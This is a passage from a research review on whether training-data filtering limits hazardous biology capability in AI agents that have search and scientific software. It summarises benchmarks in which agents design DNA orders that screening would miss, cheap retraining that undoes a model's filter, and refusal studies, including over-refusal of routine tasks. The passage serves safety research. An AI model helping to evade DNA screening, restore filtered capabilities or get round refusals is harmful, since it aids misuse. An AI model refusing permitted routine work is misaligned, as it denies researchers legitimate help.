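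Using a larger model would have two opposing effects. Filtering seems to remove more knowledge as models grow. Rathi and Radford measure this as a slowdown, the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000 times when they filtered individual tokens.

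Larger models are better at learning from what is in the prompt, and they may need very little prior knowledge of a subject to do so. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned from English documents that occasionally included a few words of French. Researchers could still get basic French out of it with the right prompt. Similarly, the small amount of hazardous text that a filter misses might be enough to help a model use a hazardous page it retrieves.

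Later studies haven't settled which effect is stronger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trained models of several sizes on protein sequences with different amounts of filtering, and measured how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability. This is useful for biological AI models, but they don't read retrieved articles. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studied how training and retrieval interact, using models of up to 3 billion weights and document collections of different sizes. Researchers could adapt its design to this question by removing a subject from the training data while leaving it in the collection the model searches.

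The experiment that a developer needs would take a much larger filtered model and an unfiltered twin, and give both the same questions twice, once with the right passage and once with a search tool. For each model, the difference between the two scores shows how much it loses by having to find and choose its own sources:

search loss = open-book score − score with search

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model scores 90% with the passage and 80% with search, while the filtered model scores 88% and 55%. The filtered model would lose 33 points when it had to search, and the unfiltered model only 10, because the filtered model was much worse at finding the right text. An open-book test alone would miss this difference. If the filtered model scored 78% with search instead, both models would lose 10 points, and the filter would give almost no protection on questions that a public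 document answers.

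## Scientific software as a substitute for missing knowledge

Software can compute some answers that no public document contains. A language model can multiply two twelve-digit numbers by writing and running a line of code, even if the result appears nowhere in its training data or on the web. Scientific software does the same for harder questions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, even if nobody has measured that shape.

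An agent with scientific software has to choose a program, prepare the input, run it and read the output, but the program supplies much of the science. In a biological AI model, which learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, that science consists of patterns in a separate set of weights, which filtering the language model's training text doesn't change. The language model may therefore need less knowledge than it would to answer alone or to work from a research paper, which it would have to find, decide whether to trust and relate to the question. A developer who relies on knowledge removal has to find out how much less knowledge the model needs when it has such software.

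Researchers have been connecting language models to scientific software since at least 2023. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry programs for jobs such as looking up a molecule's properties and planning how to make it. Coscientist, also from 2023, used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment documentation, write code and run reactions on laboratory robots. GPT-4 still had all its own knowledge of chemistry, so neither system shows how well software can make up for missing knowledge.

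### Choosing and running the software

Lee, Worland and colleagues tested the first steps of this route in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (RAND, June 2026). They studied agents built on seven recent models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

The first part was a 61-question quiz on choosing biological software, with web search allowed. Agents answered each question twice, once by picking from 53 named programs and once with no list. Thirty-two questions described only what the program had to do, such as generate protein structures. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these with the list, and all did slightly worse without it. The other 29 questions described a design goal that carried some risk, and many scores fell to between about 30% and 70%.

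Refusals and content filters explain part of the fall in accuracy, especially for the closed models, but the models were also less accurate on the questions they did answer. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the second may have been harder. They regard refusals as a brittle defence because whether a model refuses depends on how much of the goal the user reveals.

The high scores on the plain questions matter more for knowledge removal. What a protein design program does is ordinary science that a narrow filter would leave in the training data, and the developers of these programs publish descriptions of them.

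The second part tested whether agents could run two installed programs. One predicts how mutations in a viral protein affect its recognition by antibodies. Agents received the program's code and the paper that introduced it, with the results tables removed, and had to recompute some of the missing values for two viral proteins. They made ten attempts for each version of the prompt, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true value. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly refused or ran into content filters. Many of the other models succeeded often but not always, and their failures often came from a single mistake. Lee and colleagues think a careful user, even one new to the program, could have caught many of these mistakes.

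The other program designs proteins. Agents had to use it to produce a new version of a protein that shared less than 90% of its sequence with the original but kept the parts needed for its function. For a harmless fluorescent protein, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met all six scoring criteria on some attempts, but not all. The open-weight models did about as well, but the task was too simple to reveal a gap at higher skill levels. With a viral protein, agents had more trouble assembling complete input data, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 again refused or were stopped by filters.

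Some of the failures were unrelated to biology. Grok often gave up on the program because it assessed the computer as too weak to run it, despite instructions to the contrary.

Lee and colleagues also wrote several versions of the prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail, which gives a hint about the effect of missing knowledge. The extra detail didn't reliably help, as it should have if agents were failing for lack of biology, and it seemed to make them worse at the viral design task. But it did improve the fluorescent proteins. Agents given a list of the amino acids the protein needs kept nearly all of them, while agents without the list often kept only some. So an agent may need little biology to run a design program but more to get a good design from it. This evidence is weak because all seven models already had a lot of biological knowledge.

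Lee and colleagues say their results don't show that agents can engineer proteins. They scored whether the agent used the program sensibly, but didn't test whether any protein would work. A few of the fluorescent designs had the right predicted shape while sharing only 37% to 55% of the original's sequence, but nobody made them in a laboratory. The study also had no human participants, so it can't measure uplift. But it may understate what a person could achieve with an agent, because each agent got one prompt and no corrections, and nobody tried to get round the refusals.

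### Agents and experts on the same tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human experts on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and AI companies have used the benchmark to test models before release. The experts had a biology doctorate or equivalent industry experience, had used the programming language Python for at least two years, and could spend up to five hours on each task without AI help. Agents attempted each task ten times.

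| Task | Experts (mean) | Models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that join into a given sequence | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Design DNA orders that safety checks would miss | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Write code for a laboratory robot to join DNA | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. The averages leave out refusals, so only four of the eight models have a score on the second task. Of the other four, three refused every attempt and one refused more than 90% of attempts.

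The experts' scores probably understate their ability. Liu and colleagues turned all three tasks into coding problems, which suits a language model, but a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Some experts lost marks through programming mistakes. The comparison therefore measures skill at writing biological software more than understanding of the biology.

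The robot code also worked outside the simulator. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a laboratory robot to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person loaded the code and passed error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

Models did worst at designing orders that safety checks would miss, a task with no published method. This suggests that software doesn't fully replace knowledge when someone first has to work out what to compute. Yet agents did well on the first task without web search. They got the method from their weights, and it is such a common laboratory technique that a developer could hardly remove knowledge of it without making the model useless to molecular biologists.

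### The steps that still need knowledge

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where knowledge enters. ABLE is SecureBio's companion to ABC-Bench and concerns the redesign of a viral protein that the paper doesn't name. It has one planning task and eight tasks for carrying out the plan. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. The table shows scores on some of the tasks for three of the other eight models, and for 11 experts who attempted three of the tasks.

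| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole job | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Choose a design program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Identify the parts of the protein that must not change | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Devise a design strategy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Run the design program | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
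| Pick the best designs from another program's output | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did well at choosing programs, running them and reading their output. They did much worse on the two tasks that depend on knowing the protein, even though they could search the web for both. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did best of all the models at identifying the parts of the protein that must not change, but it couldn't run the design program at all. It made little or no use of its tools when identifying those parts, so Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reproducing its training data.

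To estimate the chance of getting through the whole job, Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates on the eight tasks, where success means a perfect score. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect rate on four of the tasks, so only the other four lower the result:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

The two factors of 0.3 are the knowledge tasks. If a user who knew the protein supplied both answers, the estimate would rise from under 3% to 30%. If knowledge removal instead cut each factor to 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.3%. So removal could still greatly limit an agent with excellent software, unless the user or a search supplies the missing knowledge.

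These figures are rough because each rate comes from only ten runs, and multiplying them assumes that success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. Each task also began with the correct results of the earlier ones. In practice, an early mistake would carry over, although a user could notice it and try again.

None of the three studies compares a model that has had knowledge removed with an otherwise identical one. A developer can do so with the same four runs as for search, giving both models scientific software instead of a search tool. Testing the software without a language model would also help, since a standard sequence of programs might do nearly as well as a model using them. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) includes comparisons of this kind, as well as comparisons with humans, in a set of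 76 protein design tasks.

### When the software has a filter of its own

Developers of some biological AI models have also tried to remove dangerous capabilities. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. If such filtering works, part of the answer will also be missing from the software an agent calls.

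In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents make these filters easier to undo. Besides using a biological AI model, an agent can help someone retrain it on the missing data or build a new one.

Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, spent a weekend retraining Evo 2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent collected viral sequences from public sources and trained Evo 2 on them, and it never refused. The computing cost about $760. An expert had taken several weeks to do similar work, but without some training code that other researchers later published.

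The measure of success was perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each letter of a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of letters and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each one equal probability has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viral sequences used for retraining, and from 3.60 to 3.09 on similar sequences it had not seen. The second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

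A perplexity of 3.60 corresponds to giving the right letter a typical probability of about 28%, and 3.09 to about 32%. So the filtered model did little better than guessing before the retraining, and it was still not very good on new sequences afterwards. The bigger improvement on the training sequences could be partly memorisation. Righetti and colleagues stopped the training early and say that more of it might have helped. They also think the retrained model poses little risk, because other public models are better at the relevant tasks. Their result is good evidence that an agent can handle the engineering, but much weaker evidence of how much dangerous ability came back.

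BioRiskEval, a set of tests for this kind of tampering, gives a stronger result on the same model. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that Evo 2 learned to predict a type of virus its makers had filtered out of its data, after 50 steps of training on that virus's relatives alone. This took less than an hour on one high-end processor. The team also trained simple predictors on the activations of the original filtered model, and these estimated the effects of viral mutations about as well as the same kind of predictor trained on a protein model with unfiltered data. Some of the ability had therefore survived the filter, although the model's ordinary output didn't reveal it. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and Wei and colleagues consider that far too low for reliable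 misuse.

### What filtering did to protein models

Neither experiment could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version of itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, compares filtered and unfiltered versions of protein models. Its researchers trained the models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of a popular family called ESM-2. They left viral proteins out of the filtered models' training data.

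At the largest model size, the filter lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

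The loss was very uneven across virus families. Most of it came from one family, on which the unfiltered models happened to be best. At the largest model size, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had reduced the model's ability to predict mutation effects. A developer who looked only at the average might think the filter had weakened the model on viruses that it had barely affected.

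The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Models of every size regained nearly all the lost performance. The largest needed 12 to 20 hours of processor time, or $47 to $79, to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids. Matching it on mutation effects took about a third as much computation, or roughly $16 to $24. The cost rises with the size of the model, but even a hundred times as much would be under $8,000.

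*Deep Ignorance* had a more encouraging result for text, where filtered models stayed noticeably behind after about 300 million tokens of retraining. The protein models received up to about 1.3 billion tokens, so the difference may come partly from the amount of training. It could also come from the data, since public databases hold protein sequences in a form that a model can learn from directly, while someone restoring hazardous knowledge to a text model first has to gather and select documents.

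These dollar figures cover only the final training, not the cost of finding the data or the skill needed to use it. The institute's researchers also trained just one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. They warn that filters may work less well in protein models that can look up related sequences during use. Such a model would have the same weakness as a filtered language model with a search tool.

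### Data, laboratories and DNA orders

A filter that costs less than $80 to undo is a weak barrier by itself, but someone who undoes it still needs the right data, and usually a laboratory and DNA.

Most data on known viruses are already public, as Claude Code's weekend of work demonstrated, so controls make more sense for data that nobody has published yet. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 on current hardware would cost as little as $50,000, while the database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If data are what limits the most dangerous models, cheap coding won't change much. Righetti and colleagues support a proposal to sort new pathogen data into levels by sensitivity, and to require identity checks and approval of the intended use for the most sensitive data.

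The protein study offers some support for this. When a filter removed only some groups of viruses, the effect at the second-largest model size was mostly limited to the viral families removed, so a model might not be able to make up for missing data on a new virus by learning from other viruses. But Wei and colleagues saw Evo 2 learn about a filtered virus from its relatives, which suggests that controls would have to cover the relatives too. The filtered protein models could also recover some ability from permitted data: after further training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, the largest one closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Restricting data should slow people down, but it won't reliably keep a capability out altogether.

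Laboratory work is a stronger obstacle, at least for now. Software can produce thousands of designs, but many won't work, and someone has to make and test them. If one design in a hundred works, a laboratory has to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a good one. If one in ten works, it has to test only 29. Better software thus reduces laboratory work by raising the share of designs that work, and agents that filter the designs first could reduce it further. The trials with novices found little benefit from models on the core laboratory tasks, but the participants had no robots. The three successful runs in ABC-Bench show that a model can already direct one standard procedure, though a person set up the equipment and the procedure used an ordinary kit.

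Most people who want to use a designed sequence need to order DNA, and many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. Righetti and colleagues want governments to make these checks mandatory because an agent can't get around them just by retraining a model. The checks also work whether the design came from a model's weights, a web page or a program.

Agents may still help people get past suppliers' checks on orders. The best score on the ABC-Bench task was 0.78. The task gives partial credit and tests only the computational part of the checks, not the supplier's whole procedure, so the score isn't the share of orders that would have succeeded. Still, it is a reason for suppliers to test their checks against current agents and update them.

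### Vetted access to the strongest tools

The remaining option is to restrict who may use the software. Under vetted access, a developer keeps a powerful biological AI model on its own servers and lets people use it after checking their identity and purpose. Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers of such models do this, and suggest that AI companies require similar checks before helping people modify or build them. Liu and colleagues would deny everyone help with evading DNA checks but offer the other two ABC-Bench capabilities in tiers, with more access for accredited researchers.

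Refusals are a crude alternative. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. Depending on the combination, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. LatchBio has an interest in this result because needless refusals hurt its customers, but ABLE supports it. In ABLE, seven models refused every task, even naming a suitable program. Vetting would let a developer keep strict refusals for the public without turning away researchers with a good reason to ask.

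Vetting can't do much about software that is already public. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight tool can keep it. Vetting is most useful for unreleased models that are clearly better than the public ones. Even then, the protection may be temporary if others can get similar data and build a copy as computing gets cheaper.

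A company that runs an agent for its customers can also restrict which programs the agent calls. It could connect a sensitive program only for vetted users, even if the program is free to download. A determined user could still run the program without the agent, but would lose the help with choosing settings, fixing errors and reading the output that made the agent a concern. The restriction no longer has this effect if another agent offers the same help without checks.

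## Whether a model can refuse material it was never taught to recognise

Besides external safeguards such as vetting and access limits, developers count on the model to refuse when a search returns something dangerous. Knowledge removal could make refusal less likely, because the model has to recognise that a retrieved document is hazardous. If a filter removed nearly everything on the subject from the training data, the model may take the document for an ordinary technical paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use hazardous text in the prompt, so such a model might explain the document as helpfully as any other.

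### Three abilities behind one refusal

A refusal can depend on three different abilities:

- recognising a harmful request, from what the user says;
- recognising hazardous content, from what the document says;
- declining to go on, once the model has recognised either.

If a user says he wants to make people ill and asks how a certain paper could help, any model that understands ordinary English can recognise the problem, whatever its training data left out about biology. But if the user asks only for a simpler explanation of the paper's methods, nothing in the request is harmful, so the model has to recognise the danger in the paper. Knowledge removal is most likely to damage this ability. It could also affect how the model handles technical requests that state no purpose, because it has to judge them much as it would judge a document.

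Developers teach a model to refuse separately from teaching it to recognise danger, and a model can recognise a danger and still comply, as often happens in a jailbreak. Most tests report a single refusal rate, which doesn't show whether recognition or refusal failed.

### Evidence from toxic text

Two studies from 2025 found that removing bad text from the training data can make a model harder to control. Both were mainly about offensive language and harmful requests in general, not scientific knowledge.

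Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that classifiers had scored from 0 (safe) to 5. They then taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and afterwards trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. After the mathematics training, the model trained on all the raw text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained only on text scored 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

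That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured how well refusals survived further training, not whether the model could recognise harm. The difference is also only 5 points. And a model trained only on the safest text misses facts about difficult subjects, such as massacres, which could affect its behaviour in other ways.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested recognition more directly. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The forum's share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models for each mixture. Models trained on more forum text were better at distinguishing toxic statements from harmless ones.

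The team also trained simple classifiers on the activations of the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. With 25% forum text, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the model also had more heads that were especially good at detecting toxicity.

Those heads matter for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

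| Treatment after pretraining | No forum text | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had read forum text was worse before treatment and much better after it. Weak steering only slightly reduced its general ability to predict text, but strong steering damaged that ability more than it did in the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gave it an advantage of less than 2 points. Li, Chen and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 prompts. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model that had read forum text. The difference is 15 prompts, which could be chance.

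They explain the results by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a unit vector in the direction of one concept. The entanglement Eᵢ is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is the same as, or exactly opposite to, another. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the training data included more of it. If real concepts behave the same way, a model trained on little text about a subject will have difficulty detecting that subject without also reacting to others.

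Li, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and lowered their scores in most areas of question answering.

### Whether toxicity is a good guide to science

O'Brien and colleagues' filter worked on biology, although filters for toxic text had done badly. They speculate that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. In their account, a propensity, such as being insulting or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise information, so a model can learn it from almost any text. A scientific fact is precise, and a model learns it from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. This explanation fits their own tests of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, in which filtered versions did not consistently resist further training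 better than unfiltered ones.

But the hypothesis is about what a model can produce, and a model reading a search result has to recognise hazardous material that someone else wrote. This could be easier or harder than recognising toxicity. A hateful remark may use only everyday words, so the model has to understand what they imply, whereas a paper on a hazardous subject uses specialised vocabulary that identifies the subject. However, two papers on the same subject may share almost all their terms while only one explains how to make something more dangerous, and it takes knowledge to tell which. A filtered model could therefore be good at recognising the subject but still struggle to tell which papers are dangerous.

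### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The best evidence against the worry comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which appeared early in 2026. After removing medicine from their models' training data, Rathi and Radford tried to teach the models to refuse medical questions. They compared an unfiltered model with three filtered ones, each with 1.8 billion weights:

- Document filtering deleted whole documents that a classifier had labelled medical.
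- Token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left the rest of the document in place.
- Loss masking left the medical tokens visible, but the model got no training in predicting them.

After training all four models to chat, they trained each one on health questions that the public commonly searches for, paired with one-sentence refusals, and on general instructions, paired with normal answers. They tested the models on new examples of both kinds, repeated the training three times with different random seeds, and used another language model to judge which responses were refusals.

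The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused general instructions almost as often as health questions. The exact rates appear only in a chart. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to signal a refusal with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model did better and was only slightly behind the unfiltered one, so some of its trouble may have come from writing the refusal.

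They argue that their result is compatible with the earlier findings on toxicity. A model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in toxic posts, just not in toxic combinations, so it has to judge the meaning. A model never trained on medical terms only has to notice that they are unfamiliar, which is much easier.

If that explanation is right, it limits how far the result applies to a system with search. Unfamiliar text is often harmless, since it may come from a new field or from ordinary research close to the hazardous kind. In a test on much smaller models, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, mainly when token filtering was used. Token filtering did best when the model had to refuse all of medicine and worst when it had to tell one part from another. A developer who removes one narrow part of biology needs the model to make that finer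 distinction.

The filter may also leave too many familiar words for this kind of refusal to work. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably did, because it deleted whole documents, but the encouraging refusal result comes from removing tokens.

Rathi and Radford describe their task as refusing a question that the model has no answer to. But once a search has put the answer in the context, the model has one. The unfamiliar words might still trigger a refusal, or the model might treat the passage like any other reference text. Their experiment used only questions, without retrieved passages, so it can't show which would happen.

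### Leaving recognition to a separate model

One solution is to use a second model, which has kept the relevant knowledge, to recognise the material. A developer who has used a classifier to filter training data may already have much of what this requires. Rathi and Radford's token classifier was much smaller than their largest language model, and on web text it scored 0.894 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

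That classifier, however, was trained to find medical text, not dangerous text. To filter search results with a similar classifier, a developer would need to train it on hazardous and harmless documents from the same field, or it would block both. A small classifier returns only a score, so a user can't ask it for instructions. If the developer instead uses a full language model that has the hazardous knowledge, that model needs as much protection as the one the filter was meant to replace.

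*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) compared a separate safety classifier with safety built into the chatbot. A developer can improve a separate classifier without retraining the chatbot, but the classifier takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open-source release can leave it out. In the longer term, the paper favoured a single model that understands when it is saying something unsafe. Removing a model's knowledge of a scientific subject may leave it unable to tell when what it says about that subject is unsafe.

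### Teaching the warning signs without the details

Maini and colleagues got much better results from replacing unsafe text than from only deleting it. They made the changes one after another, and each lowered the share of harmful requests the model complied with after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All raw text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
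| Plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| Plus essays on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

In one rewritten example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The team also put a warning tag at random points in unsafe text during pretraining. When the finished model generated text, software discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Together with the other changes, this brought the rate down to about 8%. Adding the tag only during later fine-tuning left it at about 30%.

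The rewriting is designed to keep the facts and change the framing, which suits a historical atrocity but not hazardous science, where the facts are the danger. The refusals and essays would transfer more easily. A developer could write non-technical material that explains which kinds of research raise concern, why journals and governments restrict them, and what a cautious scientist would do on coming across such work. The model might then recognise a worrying paper by its stated aims, even if it couldn't follow the methods. It would probably still miss one whose stated aims seemed innocent.

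Even text without correct details may have side effects. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the last stage of pretraining, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. This brought no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often raised filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. If so, the models hadn't learned anything dangerous, but a developer who adds warning material should rerun the closed-book tests to check.

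### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose to leave the knowledge in the weights and control when the model uses it. Their method, Token Inoculation, adds a special token to the model's vocabulary as a marker and trains an existing model in two stages:

1. The model reads papers from the biothreat collection that accompanies WMDP. Before training, software scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and puts the marker in front of those that score above a threshold (about 40% of them).
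2. The model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when there is no marker. Ordinary questions and conversations fill out the training data.

In normal use the marker is absent, so the model should refuse. The idea is that a model that has learned the hazardous answer can base its refusal on that answer instead of on the subject in general.

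Lee, Han and Yun tested this on several models of up to 14 billion weights. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions without answer options. The last column is the share of responses to hazardous questions in which at least one of three language-model judges found practical detail that could contribute to harm.

| Version | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions refused | Responses with harmful detail |
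|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Refusal training only | 94.7% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.4% | 0.0% | 13.8% |

Failing to answer a question correctly is different from refusing to answer it. The model unlearned with RMU almost never refused, and 91.2% of its answers to hazardous questions were wrong, but a wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker. Models that combine circuit breaking with filtering may have a similar weakness, since O'Brien and colleagues measured whether they answered correctly, not whether they refused.

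The virology questions come from an ordinary exam, so a good model should answer them. The researchers measure how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart as:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

On the figures above, selectivity is about 0.49 for refusal training alone and 0.66 for Token Inoculation. But refusal training alone let through about half as much harmful detail as Token Inoculation did. Each row comes from a single training run.

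Another of their experiments supports the original worry. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%, across 24 usable runs. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective in what they refused (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect). However, training on wrong answers might have made the models less selective for some other reason. The models had also already learned the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that never learned it would behave.

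The method is risky because the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. When the researchers supplied the marker at the start of the model's response, Qwen2.5-14B got 80.4% of WMDP's biology questions right and refused none, about the same as the original model. They acknowledge that the method is dangerous if someone gets round the marker, and recommend it only as one layer of protection, on a server where only the company can insert the marker. Typing the marker into a question didn't work and raised the refusal rate slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. An attacker who has the weights can insert it anywhere, but the researchers exclude that case.

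Token Inoculation therefore gives up the main benefit of removal, which is that a jailbroken model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. That may be a reasonable trade for a company whose model can search the web, because a search could return many of the missing facts anyway. It is a worse trade if the most dangerous knowledge is hard to find online. The method also has to work on documents, but Lee, Han and Yun tested it only on questions.

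### A test with retrieved documents

None of these refusal experiments tested whether a model with knowledge removed would decline to use a hazardous document returned by a search. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, but it scored correct answers rather than refusals. A developer who relies on the model's own refusals should run the missing experiment.

Testing this requires at least two models that differ only in whether the developer removed the knowledge, with the same chat and refusal training afterwards. Medicine could stand in for the hazardous subject, as it did for Rathi and Radford, so that nobody has to handle dangerous text. Researchers would train the models to refuse medical questions, then give them three kinds of document, each with two kinds of request.

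| Retrieved document | "Explain this in simpler terms" | A request that states a forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| From the removed subject | Should refuse, by recognising the content | Should refuse, and the request alone is enough |
| From a neighbouring subject | Should answer | Should refuse |
| From an unrelated subject that is new to both models | Should answer | Should refuse |

The top left cell matters most. If the filtered model refuses there but also refuses to explain the unrelated new documents, it is reacting to unfamiliarity. If it fails to refuse only in that cell, it can refuse but can't recognise the content. If it also fails to refuse when the request states a forbidden purpose, the problem is in the refusal training.

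The tester should also ask each model, in a separate run, whether the document belongs to the restricted subject. A model that labels documents correctly but explains them anyway knows enough to refuse, and training it on examples of refusing requests that include documents may fix the problem. The tester should sort responses into refusals, correct explanations and failed attempts, so that a confused answer doesn't count as a safe one.

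The experiment would need only about 200 documents per model to have 80% power to detect a difference between an unfiltered model that refused 90% of the restricted documents and a filtered one that refused 80% (invented figures). A second version should use documents from a single hazardous specialty and harmless ones from the same field, because a model can pass the medical version by recognising medicine. If the filtered model passes the medical version but fails the second, the developer can't rely on the model's judgement and needs a check that runs before the document reaches it.

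## Limiting what the system can search and open

A developer who can't rely on the model to recognise a dangerous document can try to keep the system from finding it. Source restriction limits which queries, sites, collections or tools the system may use, so it takes effect before the system retrieves any text. It works outside the model's weights, and some researchers argue that protection has to move outside the weights.

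### Protection outside the weights

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain the argument with a toy example. A model knows that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer makes the model forget tigers perfectly. The model still understands "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat has put the concept back, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols:

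M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With a suitable prompt, a model that has unlearned forbidden material behaves about as the original model did. Even perfect unlearning can't prevent this, because a model that never saw the material can still learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer must keep filtering what enters the context for as long as the system runs.

Their paper contains no experiments. Its tiger example is an easy case because the definition is short and the user already knows it. Someone who lacks hazardous knowledge can't type it in, but a search tool can supply it, so the argument is stronger for a system with search than for a chatbot without it.

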